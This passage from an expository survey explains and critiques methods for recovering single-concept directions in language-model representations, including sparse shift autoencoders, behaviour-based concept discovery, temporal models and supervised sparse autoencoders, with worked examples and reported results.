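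The average difference between the representations of paired texts can mix the intended concept with others that change alongside it. Suppose a model's representation has two coordinates, and one unit of sentiment adds (1, 0) to it while one unit of formality adds (1, 1). If the second text in each of 100 pairs is one unit more positive than the first and nothing else changes, the average difference is (1, 0), the correct direction for sentiment. If 40 of the second texts are also one unit more formal, the average is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (1.4, 0.4). Adding this vector raises formality by 0.4 along with sentiment, and more pairs of the same kind would give the same average. But if formality rises by one unit in 20 pairs and falls by one unit in 20 others, the changes cancel and the average is again (1, 0).

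The average does not show whether such changes cancel out. Averaging also requires knowing which text in each pair is more positive, because the differences would average to about zero if the texts were in random order. Each collection of pairs gives only one vector, so ten concepts need ten collections.

An ordinary regression could separate the directions if annotators recorded how much every concept changed in every pair, but separating them without those records is harder.

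### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues' Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) uses pairs in which several unknown concepts change, but not all of them. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Attractiveness, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis in the form f(x) = Az, where each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. For a pair of texts x and x̃, let δ = z̃ − z be the changes in the concepts. The difference between the two representations is then

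D = f(x̃) − f(x) = Aδ.

Concepts that never change within any pair drop out of this equation. If V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, then D = A_V δ_V, where A_V contains only the columns of A for those concepts. This helps because a language model may represent far more concepts than it has coordinates, which would make it impossible to recover all of z from f(x). A well-chosen collection of pairs may still vary few enough concepts that their changes can be recovered.

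An SSAE compresses each difference into estimated changes δ̂ and rebuilds the difference from them:

δ̂ = W_e(D − b_d) + b_e,  D̂ = W_d δ̂ + b_d.

Training solves

minimise E‖D − D̂‖² subject to E‖δ̂‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖δ̂‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in δ̂. The SSAE has to rebuild the differences accurately while using at most β concept changes per pair on average.

The theory makes four assumptions:

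1. The representation is linear in the concepts, f(x) = Az.
2. No column of A_V is a weighted sum of the others. The number of varying concepts therefore cannot exceed the number of coordinates, which is typically around a thousand.
3. The changes span every dimension, so no fixed linear relation holds between them across all pairs.
4. The changed sets are varied enough. For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and some do the reverse. Among pairs with the same changed set, the sizes of the changes also follow a continuous distribution.

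The first proposition shows that under assumptions 1–3 alone, without a sparsity constraint, a perfect fit recovers the changes up to an unknown invertible matrix. This is not enough for steering, because each column of W_d could still change every concept in V.

The second proposition adds assumption 4 and sets β to the true average number of changed concepts. A perfect fit then recovers the concept changes up to permutation and rescaling, and each column of W_d is a steering vector for a single concept. Neither result requires knowing which concepts changed or in which direction.

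### Why counting changes works

Suppose two concepts vary, and the changed sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are equally likely. The table shows how many entries of δ̂ are non-zero under three candidate solutions, all of which can rebuild the differences perfectly.

| Learned units | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ and δ₂ (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| δ₁ and δ₂ + cδ₁ (a shear) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5/3 |
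| Two generic mixtures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the shear, the second unit also responds when only the first concept changes, which raises the mean. With β = 4/3, the constraint rules out both wrong solutions.

The general proof uses the same count. In any invertible solution, one can match each unit to a different concept that affects it. Each unit is then non-zero at least whenever its matched concept changes, so no solution can have a lower mean than the true one. For a solution to equal the true mean, each unit must stay at zero whenever its matched concept does not change. A unit therefore cannot depend on any concept that sometimes changes while its matched concept stays fixed, which under assumption 4 rules out every other concept.

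If no pairs change only the second concept, and {1} and {1, 2} are equally likely, the true solution has a mean of 3/2 non-zero entries. The units δ₁ + cδ₂ and δ₂ have the same mean, since they also give one non-zero entry for {1} and two for {1, 2}. The constraint therefore cannot distinguish the two solutions. In the six sentence pairs, formality likewise never changed without sentiment.

The wrong solution has an odd property, which becomes visible when we write out how it rebuilds the difference. With a₁ and a₂ as the directions of sentiment and formality,

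D = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ = a₁(δ₁ + cδ₂) + (a₂ − ca₁)δ₂.

The first unit responds to both concepts, but its steering vector, a₁, changes only sentiment. The second unit responds only to formality, but its steering vector, a₂ − ca₁, also changes sentiment. Checking only what makes the units respond would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about which one isolates a single concept from checking only what their steering vectors change.

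The continuity condition excludes false solutions like "matching" in the six sentence pairs. Suppose every change has size 1, so (δ₁, δ₂) can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The units δ₁ and δ₂ − δ₁ then have two, one and one non-zero entries, respectively. The mean number of non-zero entries is 4/3, the same as for the true solution, because the second unit is zero whenever both concepts change.

### Experiments with Gemma and Pythia

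In practice, Joshi and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values, because counts have no useful gradient. A model could lower this sum just by shrinking its units and enlarging W_d, so they keep every column of W_d at length 1. Because the correct β is unknown, they train several models from different random seeds at each setting and choose the setting at which the learned units agree best between seeds. This agreement shows that a solution is stable but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

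They tested the method on final-layer representations from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Four datasets consist of word pairs, with about 100–200 samples in each:

- English and French names of household objects
- masculine and feminine words
- words that differ in gender, language or both
- English professions paired with their French or German names, which Joshi and colleagues treat as two correlated concepts.

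The other four come from existing collections: true and false answers (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, refusal, and short biographies with gender labels (Bias in Bios). The comparison includes GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs trained on much more data, and three kinds of SAE trained from scratch. It also includes a linear probe, a linear classifier with access to the labels. The table gives the MCC for Gemma.

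| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Best other SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Correlated languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

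The SSAE outperforms the other unsupervised methods on every dataset, and by a wide margin on the correlated languages. But on refusal its lead is smaller than the variation between runs, and the probe's score of 0.90 shows that the representation contains much more information about refusal than any SSAE unit captured.

The results for Pythia are weaker. On the correlated languages, the SSAE scored 0.71, while a public SAE for the same model scored 0.70. On sycophancy it scored 0.43, below the public SAE's 0.49. The large advantage on correlated concepts may therefore be specific to Gemma or to GemmaScope.

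Most of these datasets also provide little evidence about separating concepts. The language, gender and TruthfulQA pairs each vary one concept by design, so a difference-of-means vector would be the natural choice for them. Both word datasets with two concepts are better tests, but each concept takes only two values, so they do not clearly meet the continuity condition.

In all four printed gender-and-language examples that change both concepts, the masculine word is French and the feminine word is English. "Taureau" changes to "Cow", for example, and "Hen" to "Coq". If feminine and French each count as 1, and masculine and English as 0, "gender plus language" stays fixed in these pairs and could replace either concept without making the solution less sparse. The sizes of real differences vary from word to word, which may be enough to favour the true solution.

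The propositions also assume one unit per varying concept, but the main experiments used as many units as the representation has coordinates. The MCC for a single concept is then the score of the best unit, which can be high partly by chance when there are many units and few pairs. In a separate test with one unit per varying concept, the MCC was 0.99 on all four word datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. With more units, it fell to 0.70–0.76 on the word datasets and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

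### Steering with the learned directions

Joshi and colleagues tested steering on held-out pairs that differ in one concept, measuring the cosine similarity between the learned steering vector and the actual difference in representations. Methods with a higher MCC generally had more accurate steering vectors, and the SSAE's advantage was greatest on the two-concept datasets. The relationship is not reliable, though, since adding extra units lowered the MCC but made the steering vectors more accurate.

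The learned directions also transferred to new words. A vector for English to French, learned from words for people and professions, still pointed in the right direction for household objects. On these new words, vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering was most accurate at the last layer, where the case for linear representations is strongest, and almost as accurate in the middle layers.

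Joshi and colleagues also steered the text that Gemma generates. They used the gender labels in Bias in Bios to find the most relevant unit, and added its steering vector while the model continued sentences about stereotypically male professions. The SSAE vector produced mostly female pronouns at a strength of 1, while GemmaScope's needed to be stronger.

The printed samples suggest that steering changed more than gender. Without steering, the three continuations of "The CEO of the tech startup announced" are about a shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for healthcare. With steering, the CEO resigns, retires or leaves in 9 of 12 continuations. The steering vector may contain something besides gender, but the change of pronoun could also have changed the topic by itself, since "announced her" leads naturally to "announced her resignation".

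Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts drawn from a dataset can form a pair. This would make the method very easy to apply, but it weakens the case for the assumptions. In random pairs from a large collection, V contains every concept that varies anywhere in the collection. There may then be more varying concepts than coordinates, which is the problem that taking differences was supposed to avoid. A continuous concept such as formality also almost never takes exactly the same value in two random texts, so almost no pairs would show the other concepts changing while formality stays fixed.

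### Using the model's behaviour instead of pairs

The model's responses can also indicate which texts differ in a relevant concept. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) sort texts into classes by how a model responds to them, then look for the concepts that would have to change for a text to move from one class to another.

In the main example, a language model receives a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for lawyers and doctors and "no" for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, it is more likely to answer "yes" if the person is a man. The probability of "yes" falls into four ranges, which define four classes: high-income occupations, men with medium-income occupations, women with medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations. The second and third classes differ only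 in gender, while moving from the first to the second requires a change of occupation. Clustering the model's probabilities produces these classes, so nobody has to label gender or occupation.

The method assumes that the log odds between any two classes are a linear function of the concepts. It also assumes that each concept is the *causal differentiating concept* for at least one pair of classes. This means that changing that concept alone moves some texts from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept never does.

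A small network τ compresses the model's final-layer representation into one coordinate per concept. Training combines two losses:

1. A linear classifier must predict each text's class from the coordinates.
2. For classes k and l, the algorithm samples texts from both and looks for a pair that differs in only one coordinate. It minimises ‖τ(f(x_l)) − τ(f(x_k)) − δ_kl‖² over the sampled pairs, where δ_kl is a learned vector with a single non-zero entry.

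The vectors δ_kl must together cover all the coordinates. In effect, the algorithm searches for natural text pairs that differ in one concept, so nobody has to write pairs by hand.

Goyal and colleagues prove that the first loss alone identifies the concepts up to an invertible matrix and a constant shift. The argument resembles that of Roeder and colleagues, with classes in place of tokens, and it requires more classes than concepts. Two classes, such as "refuses" and "complies", could therefore identify only one concept. Goyal and colleagues also prove that the two losses together identify the concepts up to permutation and rescaling.

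However, the second theorem has a gap, because its proof assumes that any two texts from classes k and l differ in the coordinate chosen for those classes. Neither loss enforces this, since the second requires only one pair that fits. If the concepts are continuous, a rotated representation can also contain such a pair, because a diagonal step can cross the border between two classes. The problem is smaller for a two-valued concept such as gender in the example, where men and women with medium-income occupations always differ by the same step.

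In simulations with two or three concepts, the method had an MCC of 0.89–0.99, compared with 0.60–0.86 for baselines without the second loss. Goyal and colleagues then used 20,000 real biographies, with behaviour simulated from gender and income level.

| Model | Class prediction without the second loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.81 |

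They also tested public SAEs for Llama with 32,000 latents each. The two latents that best predicted the behaviour had an MCC of 0.51. Even when labels were used to choose the best latent for each concept, the SAEs' highest disentanglement score was 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the new method. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training was unrelated to this behaviour.

These results involved more supervision than the method's description suggests, because Goyal and colleagues used information that a user who did not know the concepts would lack. They gave the network the correct number of concepts. They also chose its size by its disentanglement score on validation data, and computing that score requires each person's true gender and occupation.

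In their last experiment, Goyal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful, and sorted them into three classes by how likely the model was to refuse. In a plot of two learned coordinates, the three kinds of prompt differed along the axes, but without the second loss they differed diagonally. Goyal and colleagues interpret the coordinates as harmfulness and topic. This reading is plausible, but it rests on inspecting the plot, since nobody knows the true concepts behind refusal.

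### Using the order of the tokens

Ordinary text also contains information in its order. In a legal document, for example, "appeals" early on makes "affirmed" more likely later. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use such dependencies to look for concepts without text pairs or labels. Let h_t be the model's activations at token t in some layer. They assume that

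h_t = Az_t,  z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + … + B_L z_{t−L} + Mz_t + ε_t.

The matrices B₁, …, B_L describe how concepts at earlier tokens affect those at the current token, and M describes effects between concepts at the same token. The noise terms in ε_t are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.

Identification works much as in linear ICA. After we subtract everything predictable from earlier tokens, the rest of h_t is A(I − M)⁻¹ε_t, a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian variables. ICA can recover the product A(I − M)⁻¹, up to the order and sign of its columns, but it cannot separate A from M.

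An earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper claimed that the concepts could be recovered up to permutation and rescaling, based on a theorem for nonlinear models. They now state that one of that theorem's key assumptions cannot hold in the linear setting. The theorem in the published version therefore shows only that the concepts are identifiable up to an invertible matrix.

A corollary restores the stronger result under two further conditions. First, each concept must either have no effect on others at the same token or affect at least one concept that no other concept affects. Second, the estimation must favour a sparse M.

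These conditions do not seem to be sufficient. Consider two concepts, with "previous" standing for the value at the last token:

z₁ = 0.5 z₁(previous) + ε₁,  z₂ = 0.5 z₂(previous) + z₁ + ε₂.

Both conditions can hold here, because only z₁ has an effect at the same token. Now replace z₂ with w = z₂ − z₁. Then

w = 0.5 w(previous) + 0.5 z₁(previous) + ε₂.

The new model produces the same activations with a different A and has no effects within a token. Favouring a sparse M therefore selects the false concept w, much as an algorithm for finding independent factors returns "colour minus size".

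In practice, Song and colleagues also penalise effects from earlier tokens. The false model still has the lower penalty in the example, because its absolute weights add up to 1.5 and the true model's add up to 2. The true model would have the lower penalty only if z₂ depended more strongly on its own past.

The method's main strength is its scalability. On simulated data with up to 1,024 concepts, it kept an MCC of about 0.9. Two nonlinear methods ran out of memory or failed to scale at around 200 and 16 dimensions. However, real text may not satisfy the structural conditions that simulations can be designed to meet.

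Song and colleagues ran a test on a real model, Pythia-160M. They trained on its activations for 50 million tokens of text and included effects from up to 20 tokens earlier. The activations have 768 coordinates, but most of the reported examples use 3,072 learned units, which is more than the theorem allows. The units reconstructed the activations about as well as those of ordinary SAEs and were about as easy to interpret.

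They also checked whether the method finds known patterns, such as "appeals" followed by "affirmed". They took the largest coefficient between two units that were active only in legal text and divided it by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The result was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for an SAE followed by a regression. For XML the scores were 8.63 and 0.94, and for emails 2.66 and 0.74. The comparison favours the new method because its penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation and raises the score even if the relationship is no stronger.

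Other relationships it found are easy to understand. For example, nationality adjectives predict the nouns that often follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. But a sensible relationship between two units does not show that either unit represents a single concept. If one unit responded to both nationality and formality, the nationality part could still predict the noun.

### Choosing between the methods

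| Method | What someone has to supply | Recovery in theory | Test in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Ordered pairs for one chosen concept | Correct direction if other changes balance | One concept per collection |
| Joshi and colleagues | Unlabelled pairs with varied changed sets | Order and scale unknown | At most two concepts varied by design in the word pairs |
| Goyal and colleagues | Classes of model behaviour | Order and scale unknown, with a gap in the proof | Two known concepts |
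| Song and colleagues | Ordinary text | Invertible matrix unknown | Known patterns in three kinds of text |

If the concept is known in advance and good pairs are available, averaging or a linear probe is hard to outperform. In Gemma, the linear probe scored higher than the SSAE on all four existing collections. The other methods are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, but a person still has to work out what each recovered direction means.

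The behaviour-based method finds only concepts that affect the chosen behaviour. This helps someone who wants to explain refusals, but the method cannot separate two concepts that always affect refusals in the same way. The SSAE, by contrast, can find any concept that changes within the pairs, even one that nobody meant to change, as long as it does not always change together with another.

None of these experiments separates more than a few known concepts at once in a language model, while an SAE may have tens of thousands of latents. Song and colleagues can analyse thousands of units using ordinary text, but their method leaves the concepts mixed by an unknown matrix. Joshi and colleagues point out that pairs which each change a single concept can undo such mixing. Adding a few carefully written pairs per concept to Song and colleagues' method might therefore finish the separation, provided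 the representation is linear and has at least as many coordinates as varying concepts.

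## Can weak supervision give a sparse autoencoder single-concept latents?

An ordinary SAE needs neither pairs nor labels, but training it again on the same data may produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Each run might find a different subset of many real concepts, or the runs might divide up the same activations differently.

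### Why two runs disagree

Each latent has a learned direction, and its activation is that direction's weight in the reconstruction. In the popular TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's own was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. They often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions.

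Even so, the unstable latents were not just noise, because their directions together spanned much the same subspace in every run. The axes within that subspace differed between runs, which resembles the rotation problem in linear ICA. In a synthetic test with known concepts in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual concepts.

Runs can disagree even if they learn identical directions. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0) for positive sentiment, (0, 1) for formality and (0.71, 0.71) for a blend of the two. There are then two ways to rebuild the activation vector (2, 1):

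- 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)
- 1 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't favor either. But only the first activates the formality latent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that for some sets of directions, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

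### When runs should agree

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions that rule this out. The main one is a version of the restricted isometry property,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of weights. If δ is small, the directions in use are nearly perpendicular. In the example, the difference between the two solutions is z = (1, 1, −1.41). Its squared length is 4, but Dz is zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1. If the condition holds for the difference between two solutions, they cannot give the same reconstruction unless they are identical.

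The classical theory requires this for every small combination of latents, and an SAE has far too many combinations to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, where each combination consists of the latents active on at least one of two inputs. They also assume that the weights vary continuously and that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share only that latent. The 2020 theorem on pairs used the same kind of overlap to isolate a factor. Under these assumptions, two SAEs with a small reconstruction error have nearly the same directions and weights, up to order and sign, and the remaining difference vanishes as the error goes to zero.

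Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs because nobody knows the true concepts in a real model. But every run could return the same blend of two concepts.

They tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding one at a time. The first allows negative weights, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second penalises overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the encoder's single step with five. To measure agreement between two SAEs, they matched the latents by direction, then divided the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either.

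| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative weights | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Each SAE used 40 latents per input, so the best score for Pythia, 0.63, means that two runs shared about 31 of them, compared with about 23 for the ordinary TopK SAE. The full method worked almost perfectly on synthetic data, but on both real models its runs shared fewer active latents than the ordinary SAE's did. It also had the lowest reconstruction error, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training reaches different solutions in different runs. Its error on Pythia was still 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so the theorem's guarantee is weak there.

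Greater stability also did not make known concepts easier to find. Classifiers that used only a few latents had an accuracy of 0.906–0.909 for all four versions on Pythia.

### Latents that correlate with a concept but do nothing

A latent can track a concept closely and still have no effect on the model. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, showed this with small transformers trained on three artificial languages:

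- sequences of matched brackets of two types
- arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three operands
- a simplified English with six parts of speech and ten words for each.

Since they wrote the rules, they knew what the latents should represent. They trained SAEs on the first-layer output of each two-layer transformer. Some latents matched parts of speech closely, with correlations of 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. In the arithmetic language, one latent was active almost exactly when the sequence needed one more expression (0.972).

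The results depended heavily on training details. SAEs with a penalty on absolute values gave less interpretable latents than TopK SAEs. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the English model still produced valid sentences 92% of the time with one TopK set-up, but less than 1% of the time with a different normalisation.

Menon and colleagues then clamped individual latents, holding each at a fixed value while the model generated text. They tried 11 values, from the latent's largest observed magnitude to its negative. Clamping the adjective latent had essentially no effect on how often each part of speech appeared or on how many sentences were grammatical. In the arithmetic language, when a prompt needed four more expressions, the model produced four at every clamped value they reported.

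One possible explanation is that other latents carry the same information. Another is that the next layer does not use the latent's direction. As in the SSAE example, setting a latent can change something other than what makes it respond, and training for reconstruction alone does not require that change to affect the model's behavior.

### Rewarding latents that have an effect

To encourage latents with an effect, Menon and colleagues added a loss based on pairs of tokens. Let l₁ and l₂ be the latents for two tokens, and let g(l) be the model's next-token scores when it continues from the SAE's reconstruction. The added loss is

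‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²,

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. In other words, interpolated latents should give interpolated outputs. If l₁ gives a noun a score of 4 and l₂ gives it 0, then a mixture of one quarter l₁ and three quarters l₂ should give it a score of 1. Each token's partner is the token in the same sequence with the nearest latents, which keeps the changes small.

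With this loss, the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects. For example, changing the adjective latent shifted the output in line with the language's rule that an adjective must precede a noun. But when the mix of parts of speech changed substantially, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply. The method found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none in the bracket or arithmetic languages.

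Menon and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the loss is zero if g is linear, so it favours latents with nearly linear effects. The second layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens and is highly nonlinear, and a feedforward step, which is closer to linear. The tokens that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb are the same everywhere in a sentence, so the model can predict them without attention. It needs attention for nouns, because the tokens that can follow a noun depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The bracket and arithmetic languages also need attention, because they require keeping count across many tokens.

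Menon and colleagues describe their token pairs as weak supervision, by analogy with pairs of video frames. But their loss does not require any latent to stay the same within a pair. Rotating all the latents and reversing the rotation in the decoder would change neither the nearest neighbours nor the loss. The loss can therefore favour latents that have an effect, but sparsity still has to separate the concepts.

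### Neighbouring tokens in natural text

The temporal SAE does ask some latents to stay the same. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the subject of a text usually persists from one token to the next, while grammatical details change. They call 20% of the latents high-level and the rest low-level, and train the SAE with three losses:

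1. The high-level latents alone must rebuild the activations as well as they can.
2. All the latents together must rebuild them more accurately.
3. The high-level latents for one token must be similar to those for the token before it, and different from those for tokens in other sequences.

The temporal SAEs have about 16,000 latents and were trained on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on ordinary text. The table compares the Gemma version with a Matryoshka SAE, which divides its latents in the same way but lacks the third loss, and with an undivided BatchTopK SAE. Lower values for change between tokens mean smoother latents.

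| SAE | Variance explained | Change between tokens, high-level | Change between tokens, low-level | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 (all latents) | – | 0.83 |

The temporal SAE's latents were much better for predicting an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and almost as good for predicting the token's part of speech. Across 30 concepts, steering with them also gave a better balance between adding the concept and keeping the text coherent.

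The choice of pairs affected what the latents represented. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour, accuracy on Pythia rose by 11 percentage points for identifying the question but fell by 10 points for identifying part of speech.

These results fit the theorem on content and style, with the subject of a text as content and part of speech as style. But that theorem recovers content only as a block. The third loss compares high-level latents by cosine similarity, which does not change if we rotate them all together, so separating the concepts within the block again depends on sparsity.

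The evidence for single-concept latents is weak. The temporal SAE's interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a short description to predict when a latent is active, did not improve on Gemma and was slightly lower on Pythia (0.81, against 0.83 and 0.85). In a standard test of whether a concept splits across several latents, the temporal SAE averaged 2.19 latents per concept and the Matryoshka SAE averaged 1.96. This difference is small compared with the variation between concepts, but it doesn't suggest an improvement.

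Smoothness may also be the wrong requirement for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that concept latents often fire at scattered positions, and proposes training on the average activation over a whole passage instead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that temporal SAEs still have to reproduce every token's activations, which favours surface details.

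### Assigning latents with labels

With labels, researchers can choose in advance which latent should represent which concept. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary SAE and then reserves one latent, called a slot, for each labelled concept. A second stage of training adds three losses. The first rewards the correct slot for being the most active, the second penalises correlations between the slots and the unlabelled latents, and the third requires the correct slot to help predict the model's answer.

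The main test used a version of GPT-2 trained on facts about 1,000 invented people, six for each, such as a birth date and a university. The concepts were the six kinds of fact a question could ask for. In layer 6, the most active slot was the correct one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. Yang and colleagues found in a later experiment that a linear probe can be just as accurate, so the result mainly shows that the labels were learnable.

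They also measured how many latents one concept occupies. If a concept's average activity is divided among latents in proportions B₁, B₂, …, the effective number of latents is

exp(−Σ Bₖ log Bₖ).

This measure is 4 for a concept spread evenly over four latents and 1 for a concept in a single latent. AlignSAE scored about 1, compared with hundreds to thousands for an ordinary SAE. But for AlignSAE, the formula covers only the six slots, so the score could never exceed 6 and would miss any copies of the concept among the 10,000 unlabelled latents. On a stricter measure, the mutual information gap, AlignSAE scored only 0.173, while the ordinary SAE scored 0. A score of 1 would mean that one slot carries all the information about a concept and no other slot carries any.

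A better test is whether the slots control the answer. For example, adding the university slot's direction while the model answers a question about someone's birth date should make it name that person's university. Such swaps succeeded 85% of the time at the best strength, although the abstract gives 94.8%. At five times that strength, success fell to 23%. Without the penalty on correlations with the unlabelled latents, the success rate never rose above 5%, which suggests that concepts leaking into those latents can prevent control.

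Control was much weaker for two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The slots always identified the relation correctly at both steps, but swaps succeeded in only 7.9% of cases. A linear probe and an ordinary SAE did worse still, reaching at most 2.7%. As in the artificial languages, a latent that reliably detects a concept may do little to control it. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one layer at one position cannot redirect a computation spread over many positions.

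El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and fix all the latents by label. Each concept gets a block of ten latents, which are zero whenever the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present. A decoder learns to rebuild the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They inspected more than 50 images, and swapping the blocks for brown and blond hair changed the hair colour correctly in all of them, including images with combinations of concepts that did not appear together in the training prompts. Some edits also changed other parts of the image, possibly because the method has no unlabelled latents, so anything in the prompts that the labels omit has to go into a labelled block or be lost.

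### Pairs and labels at equal cost

Unlike token pairs, labels have so far made it possible to assign a chosen concept to a chosen latent and, on one-step questions, to produce latents that reliably switch the answer from one kind of fact to another.

None of these experiments compares the two approaches using the same amount of labelling effort. Yang and colleagues compared AlignSAE with an SAE trained without labels and a probe trained with them, and Bhalla and colleagues compared temporal SAEs only with other unlabelled methods. AlignSAE's labels took almost no effort to produce because a program generated the 12,000 labelled questions from two templates for each of six facts about 1,000 people. For concepts such as sarcasm in natural text, people or a language model would have to supply the labels, and they could instead put the same effort into writing pairs that differ only in sarcasm.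 A fair comparison would allow both methods the same annotation effort and look for each concept in all of the latents, not only the reserved ones.

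## Can training make a language model's own neurons carry one concept each?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, so training one doesn't make the language model's own neurons any less mixed. Using text pairs while training the language model itself could help each neuron carry one concept. The Ada-GVAE uses image pairs in a similar way, giving both images the same value for every coordinate that seems not to have changed between them.

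Suppose a layer has m neurons, and aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for the text x. The developer first assigns each chosen concept one or more neurons. A training step then runs both texts of a pair, x and x̃, through the model. If T is the set of concepts that differ between them, the first possible loss is

L_assigned = Σ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃))²,

where the sum covers every neuron that is not assigned to a concept in T. This loss requires knowing which concepts changed. If nobody knows, a second loss can penalise the number of neurons that change. As in the SSAE, the sum of absolute changes stands in for the count:

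L_count = Σ |aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)|, over all m neurons.

The developer multiplies either loss by a weight λ and adds it to the usual next-token loss.

### A layer with four neurons

Suppose a layer uses neuron 1 for sentiment, neuron 2 for tense, neuron 3 for formality and neuron 4 for everything else. Between "The staff were super nice" and "The staff were super rude", only sentiment changes, from 1 to −1. A second model could rotate the activations of the first two neurons by 45 degrees, mixing sentiment and tense, and still make the same predictions if its next layer reverses the rotation.

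| Layer | Change in the four neurons | L_assigned | L_count | Sum of squares over all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotated | (−1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

Both losses are lower for the separate layer. The second loss needs absolute values because a rotation does not change the sum of squares, as the last column shows.

Dividing each neuron's change by that neuron's standard deviation over ordinary texts stops the model from lowering either loss by shrinking its activations. The pairs also have to cover every concept. If they only change sentiment, L_assigned lets neuron 1 change freely in every pair, so that neuron could respond to tense as well. Pairs that change only tense would rule this out.

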